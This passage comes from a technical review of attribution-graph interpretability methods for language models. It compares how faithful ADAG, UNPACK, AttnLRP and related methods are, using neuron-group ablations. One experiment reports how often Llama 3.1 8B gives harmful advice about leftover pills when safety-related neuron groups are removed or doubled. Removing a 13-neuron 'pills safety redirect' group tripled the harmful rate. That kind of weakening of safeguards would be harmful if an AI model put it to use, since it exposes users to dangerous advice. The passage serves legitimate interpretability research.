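On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the activations of the group "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Doing the same to "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels. For 22 of the 25 groups in this graph, zeroing the group left "Austin" at 94% or higher, so a group can be in the graph without mattering much by itself.

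The label "state name bias" fits less well. Removing this group corrected the model on a question whose answer is Atlanta, where it had preferred "Georgia". But on a question about a Californian city, removing the same group lowered "Sacramento" to 74.2%, while all but one of the other removals left it at 89% or higher. Removing a group that only favoured state names shouldn't have this effect.

The second test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. The table shows how often the model gave harmful advice in 50 attempts after the researchers removed a group or doubled its activations. Without either change, the model gave harmful advice 28% of the time.

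| Group's automatic label | Neurons | Removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are impressive. Removing 13 neurons tripled the rate of harmful advice, although it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Removing the last two groups had the opposite effect to what their labels imply. Without the group labeled as deflecting unsafe requests, harmful advice should have become more common, but the rate fell to zero. Removing the "unsafe" framing group doubled the rate instead of lowering it. The labels describe contributions to one output position with the gates frozen, whereas the test measures whole answers from the real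 model.

ADAG's graphs also omit two things that matter for circuits. Because ADAG freezes the attention weights, its graphs leave out any neuron's influence on where a head attends. ADAG also ignores the credit that goes to the beginning-of-text token, which is most of a neuron's input credit in later layers. This makes sense for describing what is specific to an input, but the descriptions then cover only the smaller part of what drives later-layer neurons.

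### Failures on realistic benchmarks

Most of these graphs concern short, tidy prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies LRP to real mistakes on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and long software-agent tasks. The inputs for the agent tasks average 12,374 tokens.

Tan and colleagues explain the difference between the logits of the first wrong token and a better alternative. They use AttnLRP because it was more faithful than the alternatives in earlier tests, although it doesn't strictly conserve relevance. Each node represents one token's entire residual stream at one layer, so the nodes are much coarser than neurons. Computing the edges would normally require a separate backward pass for each node, so they process many nodes in one batch and drop those with little relevance.

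Tan and colleagues include a failure only if replacing the wrong token with the alternative puts the model back on a correct course and the logits differ by more than 1. About 196 of 926 failures qualified. These mistakes therefore depend on a single token, which probably makes them easier to explain than a gradual error in reasoning. Even so, they conclude that the method gives useful signals for only some failures.

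Coarse nodes are a sensible choice for long inputs, but they can make separate signals look like one route, as the shared component m does in the earlier example. Tan and colleagues leave a systematic neuron-level analysis to later work.

### One graph for three kinds of scores

UNPACK, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, treats both attention heads and feed-forward blocks as computing weights and using them to sum values. A head sums the values of tokens, while a feed-forward block sums fixed vectors, one per neuron. UNPACK freezes these weights but also passes credit to the components that produced them, so its paths, unlike ADAG's, can run through queries and keys. It uses the same graph to score connections, paths and input tokens.

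To test the connections, they subtracted a component's output from the inputs of all later attention steps, or of all later feed-forward blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within a layer between the score and this drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward blocks.

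These correlations are high but provide little evidence about paths. Each test cuts a component's connections to every later step of one kind, rather than just one edge. The researchers also picked about five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than picking at random. More importantly, the tested score measures the strength of a component's signal, while path scores are calculated by multiplying shares of credit, which come from a different formula.

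They tested the token scores by setting input tokens to zero in order of relevance, for 300 sentences in GPT-2 small. The measure is the gap between removing the least and the most relevant tokens first:

| Method | Gap in the probability of the predicted token |
|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 |
| random order | −0.001 |

Information Flow Routes is an earlier method whose scores don't depend on which output token one wants to explain. It did almost as well as UNPACK, so this test can't show whether a method explains a particular prediction or only finds the words that matter for any prediction. Node flipping has the same weakness.

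### Which parts of the graphs have been tested

The studies differ in what they change inside the model, and this determines which claims about circuits they can support:

| Study | Units | Attention weights | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | layer outputs, SAE features | not frozen | patch single components, average the units outside a circuit |
| Arora and colleagues, neuron circuits | neurons | frozen | average neurons in or outside a circuit, rescale groups |
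| ADAG | groups of neurons | frozen | remove or double groups |
| Tan and colleagues | one token's residual stream per layer | AttnLRP | replace the output token to select cases |
| Chen, Plaat and van Stein | heads and feed-forward blocks | credit through queries, keys and values | cut a component off from later steps |

Rezaei Jafari et al. and Arora et al. measure faithfulness and completeness, but only for sets of units. ADAG tests the roles of its groups but doesn't report in its main experiments how much of the model's behaviour a whole graph reproduces. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which looks for factual knowledge in attribution graphs, includes an experiment that patches one node at a time.

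RelP's agreement with activation patching may not extend to the neuron graphs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured this correlation for whole layer outputs on one task, without freezing attention, whereas Arora and colleagues freeze attention and score single neurons. Repeating the comparison with activation patching on a sample of those neurons would show how much freezing the attention weights matters.

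None of the main experiments with RelP, neuron circuits, ADAG or UNPACK compares the score of a whole path with the effect of patching that path. UNPACK comes closest, because it gives high ranks to connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. But this tests only the ranking of individual connections in a known circuit, not the size of any path's effect.

The Dallas question would be a good place to start, since its graph might contain a path from a "Dallas" neuron through a "Texas" neuron to one that promotes "Austin". To test this path, one could take the "Dallas" neuron's activation from a question about Tulsa, let only the "Texas" neuron receive it, and pass the resulting change only to the "Austin" neuron. The path's edge weights predict how far the "Austin" logit should move. Removing a group can't test this prediction, because it blocks every path through the group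 at once. When the "Dallas Texas" group was removed, "Austin" was still the model's most likely answer, but the removal couldn't identify the remaining routes to it.
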